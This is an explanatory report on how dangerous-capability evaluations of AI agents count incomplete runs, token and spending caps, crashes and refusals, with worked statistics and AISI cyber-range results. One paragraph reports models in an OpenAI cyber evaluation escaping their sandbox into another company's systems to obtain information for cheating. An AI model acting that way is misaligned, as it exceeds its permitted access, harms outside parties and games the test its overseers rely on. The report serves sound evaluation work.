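# Incomplete runs, timeouts and spending caps in dangerous capability evaluations

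## How an agent test runs and what can end it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable someone to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to make a pathogen. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. A high score on a hard task does not by itself show danger. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes a "gate", the point past which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. A novice and a state intelligence service start at different distances from the same gate, and the test should measure how much closer the model brings each one.

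The result feeds a decision about safeguards. Developers and regulators set risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which they require stronger protection, such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, laid out the chain from test to decision in an early guide. The evaluator tunes the agent on practice tasks, runs it on the test tasks with a token budget for each, scores the runs and combines the scores. The guide then recommends protections to match the total. (A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

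The budget for a test can change the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase could be enough to move the model across a threshold.

### One run from start to finish

Cyber evaluators often use capture-the-flag tasks. The evaluator sets up an isolated computer system (a sandbox) with a security weakness and hides a secret string (the flag) where only a successful attack can reach it. A run is a single attempt by an agent at one task.

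A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, turns it into an agent. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, typically a command line and Python. The model replies with its reasoning and a command to run, such as a scan of the target for open ports. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next reply. Each model call is a turn. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page in the manual for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, describes the standard version of this loop, which repeats until the model calls a submit tool.

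Single steps also have time limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI-led study of seven benchmarks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) cut off tool calls after 180 seconds on tasks that used a sandbox. The model then got an error message and could try something else, so a hung command didn't end the run. They allowed each model call 90 minutes and reran any run that hit that limit.

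Meanwhile the conversation grows, and a model can read only so much at once. The smallest context window among the models in the main part of that study was 200,000 tokens. To continue a run beyond that limit, scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. By default, Inspect compacts the conversation when it fills 90% of the window, as AISI's *Compaction* explains, while McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. The scaffold keeps the original instructions, and a model, usually the one under test, summarizes the state of the work, the important discoveries and the next steps. Inspect also offers cruder methods that delete old tool results or drop the oldest messages, and it can warn the agent to save notes to a file first. The agent can lose information each time. If a password from turn 12 is missing from both the summary and the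 notes, the agent has to find it again.

When the agent submits, a scorer checks the result. For a capture-the-flag task it compares the submitted string with the flag, and for a software task it runs tests on the changed code. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, gives partial credit for each of 32 steps. Many evaluators accept one submission per run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999, and in one version of their experiment they told the agent whether each submission was correct. Such feedback is fairly realistic for cyber tasks, because a real attacker can often see whether the attack worked.

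### The ways a run can end

Plenty of runs never get as far as a correct submission. These are the possible endings:

| Ending | What happens | What it tells about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The scorer accepts the result | It can do the task under these conditions, unless it cheated |
| Wrong final answer | The agent submits and the scorer rejects the result | It failed with budget left over |
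| Giving up | The agent stops calling tools, or declares the task impossible | It failed or lacked persistence; the scaffold matters too |
| Refusal | The model or the provider's filter declines to go on | Something about safeguards, little about ability |
| Token cap | The run uses up its tokens | It had not succeeded within that many tokens |
| Turn cap | The run uses up its model calls | It had not succeeded within that many turns |
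| Wall-clock limit | Real time runs out | A mixture of the model's pace and the speed of the servers |
| Spending cap | The bill reaches a set sum | It had not succeeded for that money at those prices |
| Repetition guard | The scaffold detects the same action or answer again and again | It was probably stuck |
| Infrastructure fault | A server, network or sandbox breaks | Usually nothing |
| Halt by the operator | A person stops the run | It depends on the reason |

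*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of agents on office, everyday and technical tasks, uses a fixed rule to assign each run exactly one terminal reason. If the reason lies in the model's behavior or in a limit, the run counts toward the score. If a server or the agent framework failed, the evaluators rerun the task once and keep both records. This is a sensible first cut, but it groups wrong answers, which are complete observations, with runs that a cap stopped halfway. Those runs are censored, meaning that the evaluator knows their outcome only up to the cut-off, though evaluators usually mark them as failures.

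Whether a model gives up depends partly on the scaffold, since the same reply can end a run in one evaluation but not in another. When the model replies with text and requests no tool, *AGIBenchmark* ends the run without a reminder. *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents on work that proceeds in parallel, labels the same behavior an incomplete stop. The standard Inspect agent instead prompts the model to continue or submit.

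Refusals are a particular problem in dangerous capability tests. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error unless the evaluator chooses otherwise. The run continues, and the scorer grades whatever the agent produced. A model that can carry out an attack but refuses to will then look like one that cannot, even though anyone who gets around the refusal could use that ability.

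Repetition guards save money by ending hopeless runs, but researchers must use their judgment to decide how much repetition to allow. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, stops a run after five identical actions in a row. McFadyen and colleagues used another AI model as a judge and ended a run once the judge found at least three consecutive submissions that meant the same thing. A guard like the one in *WorldBench* could also stop an agent that was only checking repeatedly whether a slow scan had finished.

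Most infrastructure faults are easy to classify. METR's (2024) guidelines on getting a model to show its full ability separate "spurious" failures, which an evaluator can easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A dropped network connection is plainly spurious. But an agent can also crash its own environment, and AISI allows for evaluations in which an error during the run is a meaningful outcome.

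Operators stop runs for reasons ranging from a hung process to a safety problem. Musheno recounts a safety problem that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. An operator who halts a run like that has learned a lot about the model, whatever the scorer records.

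To classify how runs ended, evaluators need a record of each ending. Inspect's log format, documented in AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, has fields for the limit that halted a run and the reason it was triggered, along with errors, retries, turns and metered tokens. If the record lacks a clear reason, evaluators have to infer it from traces. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that brings many agent benchmarks under one system, lists signs of a timeout: a running time within about 5% of the limit, or a last message that breaks off in the middle of an action. It also warns that a timed-out run may contain an ordinary mistake, in which case the reviewer should note both.

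### How tokens add up

Token caps bite sooner than the amount of new text would suggest, because the model re-reads its whole context on every turn. Suppose each turn adds *g* tokens to the conversation, counting both the model's reply and the tool's output. On turn *k* the model reads about *k·g* tokens. Over *n* turns the input comes to

*g*·(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *g·n*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ *g·n*²/2.

With *g* = 1,000, a run of 100 turns uses about 5 million input tokens, although the conversation itself is only 100,000 tokens long. A run of 200 turns uses about 20 million. Because doubling the turns roughly quadruples the tokens used, doubling a token cap allows only about 40% more turns.

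Compaction makes this growth nearly linear. With the 130,000-token trigger that McFadyen and colleagues used, and assuming that the summary and instructions together take up 10,000 tokens, the context swings between 10,000 and 130,000 tokens after the first 130 turns. Each turn then uses about 70,000 tokens on average, however long the run has lasted. A thousand turns use roughly 70 million tokens, compared with 500 million under the formula without compaction.

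Caching makes the bill grow much more slowly than the token count. Providers store the part of the conversation they have already processed and charge far less to read it again. AISI's *Setting Limits* includes a sample price file in which one Anthropic model costs $2 per million tokens for fresh input, $10 for output, $2.50 for writing to the cache and $0.10 for reading from it. At those prices, the 200-turn run without compaction would cost about $41 with all input charged at the full rate and about $3 with caching, assuming that the model wrote 300 of every 1,000 new tokens.

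A "5-million-token cap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues counted all input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test, but not those of any AI judge. Inspect also counts everything by default, but it can count output alone or a weighted mix. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can build cheap tools for repetitive jobs. They gave cached input one-tenth the weight of fresh input and gave output double weight. For the agent in the example, again without compaction, a cap of 5 million stops the run after about 100 turns if every token counts, about 300 under Sonthalia and colleagues' weights, and more than 16,000 if only output counts. When agents hand work to subagents, the evaluator also has to decide whose tokens to include. *Async-RBench* applies one shared cutoff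 to the main agent and all its subagents.

### Converting turns, hours, tokens and money

Evaluators state limits in different units, so comparing two evaluations usually means converting between units, and there is no fixed conversion rate. McFadyen and colleagues estimated rates from their own runs on two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real code) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). They recorded how many tokens each run had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped it, averaged these counts within each model, and took the median across models.

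| Published limit | Benchmark | Approximate tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 turns | SWE-Bench Pro | 473,000 |
| 250 turns | SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million |
| 3.3 hours | TerminalBench | 7.3 million |

The two SWE-Bench Pro figures are a rough check on the formula. Five times as many turns should use 25 times as many tokens, but the estimate is about 34 times. The most likely explanation is that later turns added more text than early ones. Solving for *g* gives around 400 to 500 tokens for these runs, half the figure in the example above. A cyber agent that reads long scan results could easily have a larger *g*.

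Converting from hours is less reliable, because it depends on how fast the provider serves the model and how long the tools take. Inspect therefore has two clocks. One measures real time, and the other is meant to exclude waiting, such as time spent in a queue for a busy model. *AGIBenchmark* based its time limit on the slowest model in the study, giving each run a little over six hours so that every model could use its full token budget.

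The best cost figures come from AISI's joint study of cyber tasks with Irregular, an AI security firm. AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens, and they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $2 per million, 50 million tokens of uncached input would cost $100, so caching probably explains much of the difference, along with runs that finished early. Irregular instead capped its runs at 1,000 turns, which allowed roughly a hundredfold range in spending. The average cost was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, but a few of the hardest approached $100 a run.

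## Counting runs that did not finish

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten runs at one hacking task, each with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 2, 5 and 8 million tokens. Two crash because a server fails, one at 3 million tokens and the other at 6 million. The remaining five reach the cap without succeeding. The reported success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how the evaluator counts the two crashed runs.

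The simplest rule is to score every run without a success as a failure, which gives 3 out of 10, or 30%. Under this rule, a run that ended because a server broke counts as a failure by the model. In most benchmarks that is only unfair to the developer, but in a dangerous capability test it makes the model look safer than it may be.

Dropping the crashed runs leaves 3 successes out of 8, or 37.5%, but it also discards some information about the model, because in one of those runs the agent had used 6 million tokens without succeeding before the crash. Many evaluators prefer to drop crashed runs because a server fault is not evidence about the model.

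Dropping crashed runs also tends to raise the score, even when crashes are random. An agent that succeeds early stops early, which leaves less time for a crash, so most crashes happen in runs that were slow or would have failed. Suppose a model solves a task in half of its runs, always at 2 million tokens, and the other runs continue to a cap of 10 million. If server crashes end 10% of the active runs in every million tokens, about 81% of the runs that would succeed finish, but only 35% of the others do. The success rate among finished runs is then about 70%, although the true rate is 50%.

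Repeating the broken runs, as *AGIBenchmark* and McFadyen and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. An evaluator who repeats runs until all of them finish ends up, on average, with the same 70%, because the final set again contains only runs that did not crash. Resuming a crashed run from a saved copy of its state would avoid the problem. The effect is probably small for McFadyen and colleagues, since few model calls should reach their 90-minute limit, though longer runs make more calls and so have more chances to reach it.

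Partial credit keeps some of the information in an unfinished run. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts at *The Last Ones* and averaged 22 of the 32 steps over all ten. The seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which a score of 30% leaves out. But an average of steps treats every step as equally hard, and an attacker who gets through 18 of them has not taken over the network. A crash also cuts the count short, so the partial score of a crashed run is only a minimum. Partial credit wouldn't help with the task in the example, which has a single flag.

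The last option is to treat the crashed runs as censored, which means the evaluator uses the data from each run up to the crash and makes no claim about what would have happened afterward. This requires measuring success as a curve over the course of a run instead of as a single rate.

### The success curve

Let *T* be the number of tokens a run would need to succeed if nothing interrupted it. If the agent would never succeed, *T* is infinite. The success curve *S*(*t*) is the probability that a run succeeds within *t* tokens:

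*S*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*).

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on predicting how much work an agent will need, sets up the problem in nearly the same way, but with model interactions instead of tokens. If the evaluator stops a run at a cut-off *C*, the recorded length is the smaller of *T* and *C*.

To estimate the curve, McFadyen and colleagues scored each run 0 until the agent first produced a correct result and 1 from then on. The estimated *S*(*t*) is the average score across all runs at *t*. A run that never succeeds counts as 0 at every *t*.

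If the two crashed runs had also continued to the cap without success, the curve would be zero below 2 million tokens, 10% from 2 million, 20% from 5 million, and 30% from 8 million to the cap at 10 million. The evaluator would know the status of all ten runs at every point up to the cap, because an agent that reached 10 million tokens without a solution had none at any earlier point. Each run has probability *S*(*t*) of having succeeded by *t*, so the expected value of the fraction that succeeded is exactly *S*(*t*). With only ten runs, the fraction can differ from *S*(*t*) by chance, but it is unbiased. Scoring capped runs as failures is therefore fine, so long as "failure" means "no success within 10 million tokens".

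The data give almost no information about success beyond the cap. All seven unsuccessful runs might have succeeded by 11 million tokens, or none might ever have succeeded, so *S*(11 million) could be anything from 30% to 100%. The data therefore don't support a chart that continues the curve as a flat line beyond the cap.

The curve can also mislead when read at a point below the cap. If the scaffold shows the agent its budget, an agent with 10 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring, while an agent with only 5 million would hurry. The curve's value at 5 million would then differ from what a 5-million cap would have produced.

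The curve also never falls, since it credits a run from its first correct submission even if the agent later replaces that with a wrong one. This matters in the version of the experiment without feedback, where McFadyen and colleagues let runs continue until the tokens ran out or the repetition guard stopped them, then worked out when a correct answer had first appeared. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Crediting any correct submission suits cyber tasks better, since attackers can often check their own results.

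Drawing the curve requires the token count at which each run succeeded, not just an average. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve real machine learning research code, a Claude agent with a 12-hour limit stopped after 0.8 hours on average. That average alone doesn't show whether the agent solved tasks quickly or quit early. Its success rate was 19.8%, so quitting early must account for much of the low average.

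### Bounds and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Crashes make the simple average unreliable because they happen at different points. At 7 million tokens, the evaluator in the example knows the status of eight runs but can only guess what the status of the two crashed runs would have been.

One response is to refuse to guess and give a range. The low end assumes that neither crashed run would ever have succeeded, and the high end assumes that each would have succeeded right after its crash:

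- low end at *t* = successes by *t*, divided by all runs
- high end at *t* = (successes by *t* + crashes before *t*), divided by all runs

At the cap, this gives 3/10 and 5/10, or a range of 30% to 50%. The range requires no assumption about why the runs crashed. Its width at the cap is the share of runs that crashed, so fixing the servers would narrow it.

A single best estimate requires an assumption. The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual method in 1958, and medical researchers use it when patients leave a trial early. At each success, the method calculates what fraction of the runs still active just before that point did not succeed there. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share of runs without a success so far.

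| Tokens | Event | Runs active just before | Fraction without a success here | Share without a success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Success | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 million | Crash | 9 | – | 90% |
| 5 million | Success | 8 | 7/8 | 78.8% |
| 6 million | Crash | 7 | – | 78.8% |
| 8 million | Success | 6 | 5/6 | 65.6% |
| 10 million | Cap | 5 | – | 65.6% |

The estimate at the cap is 1 − (9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6) = 34.4%. A crash removes a run from the active group, which leaves the estimate unchanged at that point but makes each later success count for slightly more.

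The method assumes that each crashed run had the same chance of later success as the runs that were still active when it crashed. That chance is 1 − (7/8 × 5/6), or 27%, for the run that crashed at 3 million tokens, and 1/6, or 17%, for the one that crashed at 6 million. Adding these to the three real successes gives 3.44 out of 10, the same result as before.

| Tokens | Crashes as failures | Crashed runs dropped | Kaplan–Meier | Possible range |
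|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10% | 12.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 million | 20% | 25% | 21.3% | 20–30% |
| 8 to 10 million | 30% | 37.5% | 34.4% | 30–50% |

The top row shows most clearly why crashed runs should not be dropped. At 2 million tokens, no run had crashed and one in ten had succeeded, so the success rate was 10%. Dropping the runs that crashed later raises it to 12.5%.

Without crashes, the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the plain share of successes. With three successes in ten runs, the estimated share of runs without a success is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10, so the success rate is 30%. Some recent uses of the method on AI agents are like this. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plots how long agents go before making a claim that ends the episode, and censors at step 20 every agent that has not made one. Because all the agents share one cut-off, counting would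 have given the same curves. The method improves on counting when the cut-offs differ, either because runs crash or because, as in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, the system sets a separate limit for each task.

The estimate comes with a margin of error, which researchers usually get from a formula by Major Greenwood. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which measures how long agents wait for a larger reward, uses it for 95% intervals. The standard error is the share without a success, multiplied by the square root of a sum over the successes. When one run succeeds at a time, each success adds 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) to the sum, where *n* is the number of active runs. In the example:

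0.656 × √(1/90 + 1/56 + 1/30) ≈ 0.164.

The 95% interval is 34.4% plus or minus 32 points, or roughly 2% to 66%. The formula is crude for so few runs, but it correctly shows that with ten runs, chance matters far more than the choice between 30%, 34.4% and 37.5%. Adding runs reduces the noise but not the bias from how crashes are counted. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to about 31% to 38%, which is narrower than the gap between counting crashes as failures and dropping them.

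### When crashes are informative

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is reliable only if the crashed runs had the same prospects as the ones that continued. If they didn't, statisticians call the censoring informative, because the crash is evidence of how the run would have ended.

Long runs crash more often because they last longer. This biases the score if an evaluator drops crashed runs, but Kaplan–Meier avoids that bias because it compares each crashed run only with others that got just as far. Its estimate does become biased when an evaluator pools several tasks and the hard ones crash more at the same token count. This could easily happen with cyber tasks, because hard ones often involve bigger simulated networks and slower scans. An agent then takes more hours to use a million tokens, which gives the servers more time to fail.

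Suppose an evaluator pools ten runs on an easy task with ten on a hard one. On the easy task, eight runs succeed at 5 million tokens and two reach the cap. The model would never succeed on the hard task, and five of those runs crash at 3 million tokens. The true success rate over both tasks is 8 in 20, or 40%. But only 15 runs are still active at 5 million tokens, most of them on the easy task, so Kaplan–Meier gives 8/15, or 53%. Estimating each task separately gives 80% and 0%, which average to 40%.

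Good evidence shows that success depends heavily on the task, at least in software work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task in 67,074 runs of one coding agent on 6,306 tasks. The intraclass correlation was 0.797, so about 80% of the variation in success was between tasks and 20% was between attempts at the same task. Estimating task by task should therefore remove much of the bias. This is less practical with only five runs per task, the number McFadyen and colleagues used, because one or two crashes can leave very little data for the estimate.

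*SREGym* (2026) reports a case where cut-offs were concentrated in the hardest work. Its agents diagnose and repair faults in running computer systems, sometimes with misleading extra signals added as noise. One agent, Stratus running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, appeared to use fewer tokens per run with noise because it had more to investigate and often ran out of time. Anyone comparing only the token averages would have wrongly concluded that noise reduced the tokens needed to do the job.

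Informative censoring can also make an agent look less capable than it is. A half-working exploit may crash the server it targets, in which case the crashed runs were closer to success than the ones that continued. The same is true of runs that an operator halts because the agent is about to do something dangerous. No formula can detect this from token counts, so someone has to read the transcripts of the crashed runs. If the cause remains unclear, only the 30–50% range still holds.

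### Wrong answers are failures

If a test accepts only one submission, an agent that submits a wrong final answer at 4 million tokens has failed, and a larger cap would not have changed that. The run's *T* is therefore infinite, and it should stay in the denominator along the whole curve. It should not be treated as censored at 4 million tokens, as a crashed run would be, because a crash prevents the evaluator from seeing the outcome, even though both runs stop short of the cap.

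Censoring runs that ended with a wrong answer can inflate the estimated success rate slightly or enormously. If one of the five capped runs in the example had instead ended with a wrong answer at 4 million tokens, the correct estimate would still be 34.4%, but censoring that run would raise it to 38.3%. The error is much larger if a model submits wrong answers after 1 million tokens in nine runs and succeeds at 5 million in the tenth. If the evaluator censors the nine, the only run still active at 5 million succeeds, so Kaplan–Meier gives a success rate of 100% when the real rate is 10%.

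*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, handles unfinished runs well. It gives a hard failure an infinite time to success but censors a timeout, because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". It also includes episodes with no successes.

A run in which the agent gives up should be scored like a wrong answer, provided the scaffold would really let the run end there. Scoring runs stopped by a repetition guard as failures, as McFadyen and colleagues did, is probably closer to the truth than treating them as censored. In theory they are censored, because the evaluator cut them off, but the guard picks out runs that seem hopeless, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate would treat them as having the average prospects of the runs still active. Scoring them as failures will still sometimes fail an agent that was about to change its approach.

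Refusals are worse, because a model may refuse just as its attack is about to work. To measure ability, an evaluator can treat the outcome of every refused run as unknown and report a range, or test a version of the model without its safeguards.

### Zero Energy

AISI did the latter on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, and published the results in December 2026. Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left attackers a way into *The Last Ones* but not into Zero Energy, so an agent had to find a weakness the designers had missed.

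The network had automated defenses but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error also gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. These conditions make each success somewhat less impressive, but they don't affect how to count the runs.

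The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The paper describes both Astra models as successful "in every completed run", which in effect excludes the interrupted run from the count.

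For GPT-6 Astra, the possible results are these:

| Twelfth run | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a failure | 11/12 = 91.7% | 61.5–99.8% |
| Dropped | 11/11 = 100% | 71.5–100% |
| Assumed to succeed | 12/12 = 100% | 73.5–100% |

These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which suit small samples better than Greenwood's formula. The 73.5% in the bottom row is the success rate at which a model would get 12 out of 12 only 2.5% of the time, since 0.735¹² ≈ 0.025. The same interval applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, so these counts can't show that the newer model is more reliable.

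The Kaplan–Meier estimate reaches 100% if at least one successful run used more tokens than the interrupted run had used, but stops at 91.7% if the interrupted run had already used more tokens than all the others. The fault was unrelated to the model, so there is no particular reason to think the run was going badly. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so there was plenty of time for a fault to occur.

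None of this matters much for the decision at stake. One of OpenAI's criteria for its top cyber risk level, "Critical", is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from only a high-level goal. Eleven successes settle that question for this network, whatever would have happened in the twelfth run. But the intervals cover only further runs on Zero Energy. Outcomes in coding cluster strongly by task, so a model could do much worse on a different network even if its true success rate on this one were 100%.

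If a weaker model had failed 11 times before a fault stopped its twelfth run, its possible success rate would range from 0% to 8.3%, and evaluators could not tell whether it was able to solve Zero Energy at all. Lost runs also matter in the middle of the scale. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on *The Last Ones*. If two of the other seven had been crashes, the possible range would have been 30% to 50%, as in the worked example.

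GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more reliable evidence, but only of what it can do within the test's limits. Even 12 failures in 12 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

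## What larger token budgets reveal

A capped run doesn't show what the agent would have done with more tokens, so evaluators must raise the cap and rerun the test to find out. Several groups did so in 2026 and found large gains on cyber tasks and hard mathematics, mixed results in software and AI research, and almost no gain on medical conversations.

### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators had a fair reason to keep caps low, since larger budgets mostly raised costs without helping models get further. According to AISI's joint study with Irregular, most models stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly.

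AISI and Irregular each ran a subset of their private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released during that month. AISI capped runs at 50 million tokens and Irregular at 1,000 turns. Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made productive use of 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluators typically allowed. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

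Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

*S*(*t*) ≈ *a* + *b*·log₂ *t*.

In AISI's example, success rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so *b*, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. That gain takes 2 million extra tokens when the budget goes from 2 million to 4 million, but 25 million when it goes from 25 million to 50 million. The pattern has to break down eventually, since success can't exceed 100%, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale doesn't show where.

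AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability* (2026), suggests why the line is so straight. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens rose with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs up to twice as many tokens. If a test suite has as many tasks of one to two hours as of two to four hours, and so on up the scale, each doubling of the budget brings a similar number of new tasks within reach, and the success rate climbs by equal steps. If that is right, the shape of the curve depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. With few long tasks in the suite, the curve would flatten early even if the model could handle long tasks.

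The link between human time and tokens is loose, though. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round numbers rise faster than the fitted power, which would multiply the tokens by at most 40 between an hour and a 40-hour week. Newer models can also succeed with far fewer tokens. AISI's cyber suite has six tasks that take human experts more than eight hours, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, a clear example of a cap hiding an ability.

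AISI cautions that the joint study covered only cyber tasks, couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, and had too few runs to estimate any single success rate precisely. The 8% figure also rests on few tasks. AISI's capture-the-flag suite had 71 tasks when McFadyen and colleagues used it, and 8% of that would be about six.

### The Last Ones

Most capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but AISI built *The Last Ones* to test whether an agent can keep an attack going. The agent starts with access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The network has no defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI first estimated that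 a human expert would need 14 hours, then later raised the estimate to about 20.

In March 2026, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on this network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain and only had to let the agent run longer.

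Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. This was nearly a sixfold increase in eighteen months, while using ten times as many tokens produced a gain of at most 59%, so an attacker with an old model could not have closed the gap by buying more tokens. But the two effects compound. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would bring the average to about 15.6, and the best single run in the study reached step 22.

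For a safety decision, whether the agent ever finishes the attack may matter more than how many steps it completes. No model that AISI tested completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a 10-million-token cap would have recorded no completions by any of these models. In May, AISI reported that with up to 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The choice of cap therefore decides whether an evaluation finds that these models can take over a small, undefended corporate network on their own. AISI thought performance would probably keep improving past 100 million tokens.

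Some models stall whatever the budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. The average curve doesn't show whether such a model lacks the skill for one particular step or can't sustain a long attack. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on this network and found that two curves had flattened by the cap. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the steps.

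No model in the March study completed AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, even with a larger token budget. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. By May a better model, the newer version of Mythos Preview, had completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Full attempts have become more expensive as the networks have become harder. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run on *The Last Ones* cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost about five times as much. The models have different prices, so the difference in cost doesn't show the difference in tokens used. Still, an evaluator who had kept the older spending level would probably have missed many of GPT-6 Astra's solves.

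### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

The AISI and Irregular results did not show whether performance on other kinds of tasks responds to larger token budgets in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cyber. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without. The researchers also included AISI's existing cyber data, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

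FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and the agent can write and run code to work on them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, and the models answered them without tools.

For each benchmark outside cyber, the researchers compared success at their own cap with success at the budget that published evaluations typically allow. Where published budgets varied, they used the upper end of the range.

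| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

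The last column, which is not in the study, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose almost as fast as scores on FrontierMath. TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the researchers had raised the budget by only 37%. The estimate is rough because the gain has a margin of about 1 point either way, but the curves of all six models were still rising at the cap.

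Performance on SWE-Bench Pro stayed nearly flat as the token budget grew, at least under this setup. Few unsuccessful runs used up their tokens. The repetition guard ended most of them, so a higher cap would not have helped those runs. Larger budgets might help more with a scaffold that pushed the agent toward new ideas.

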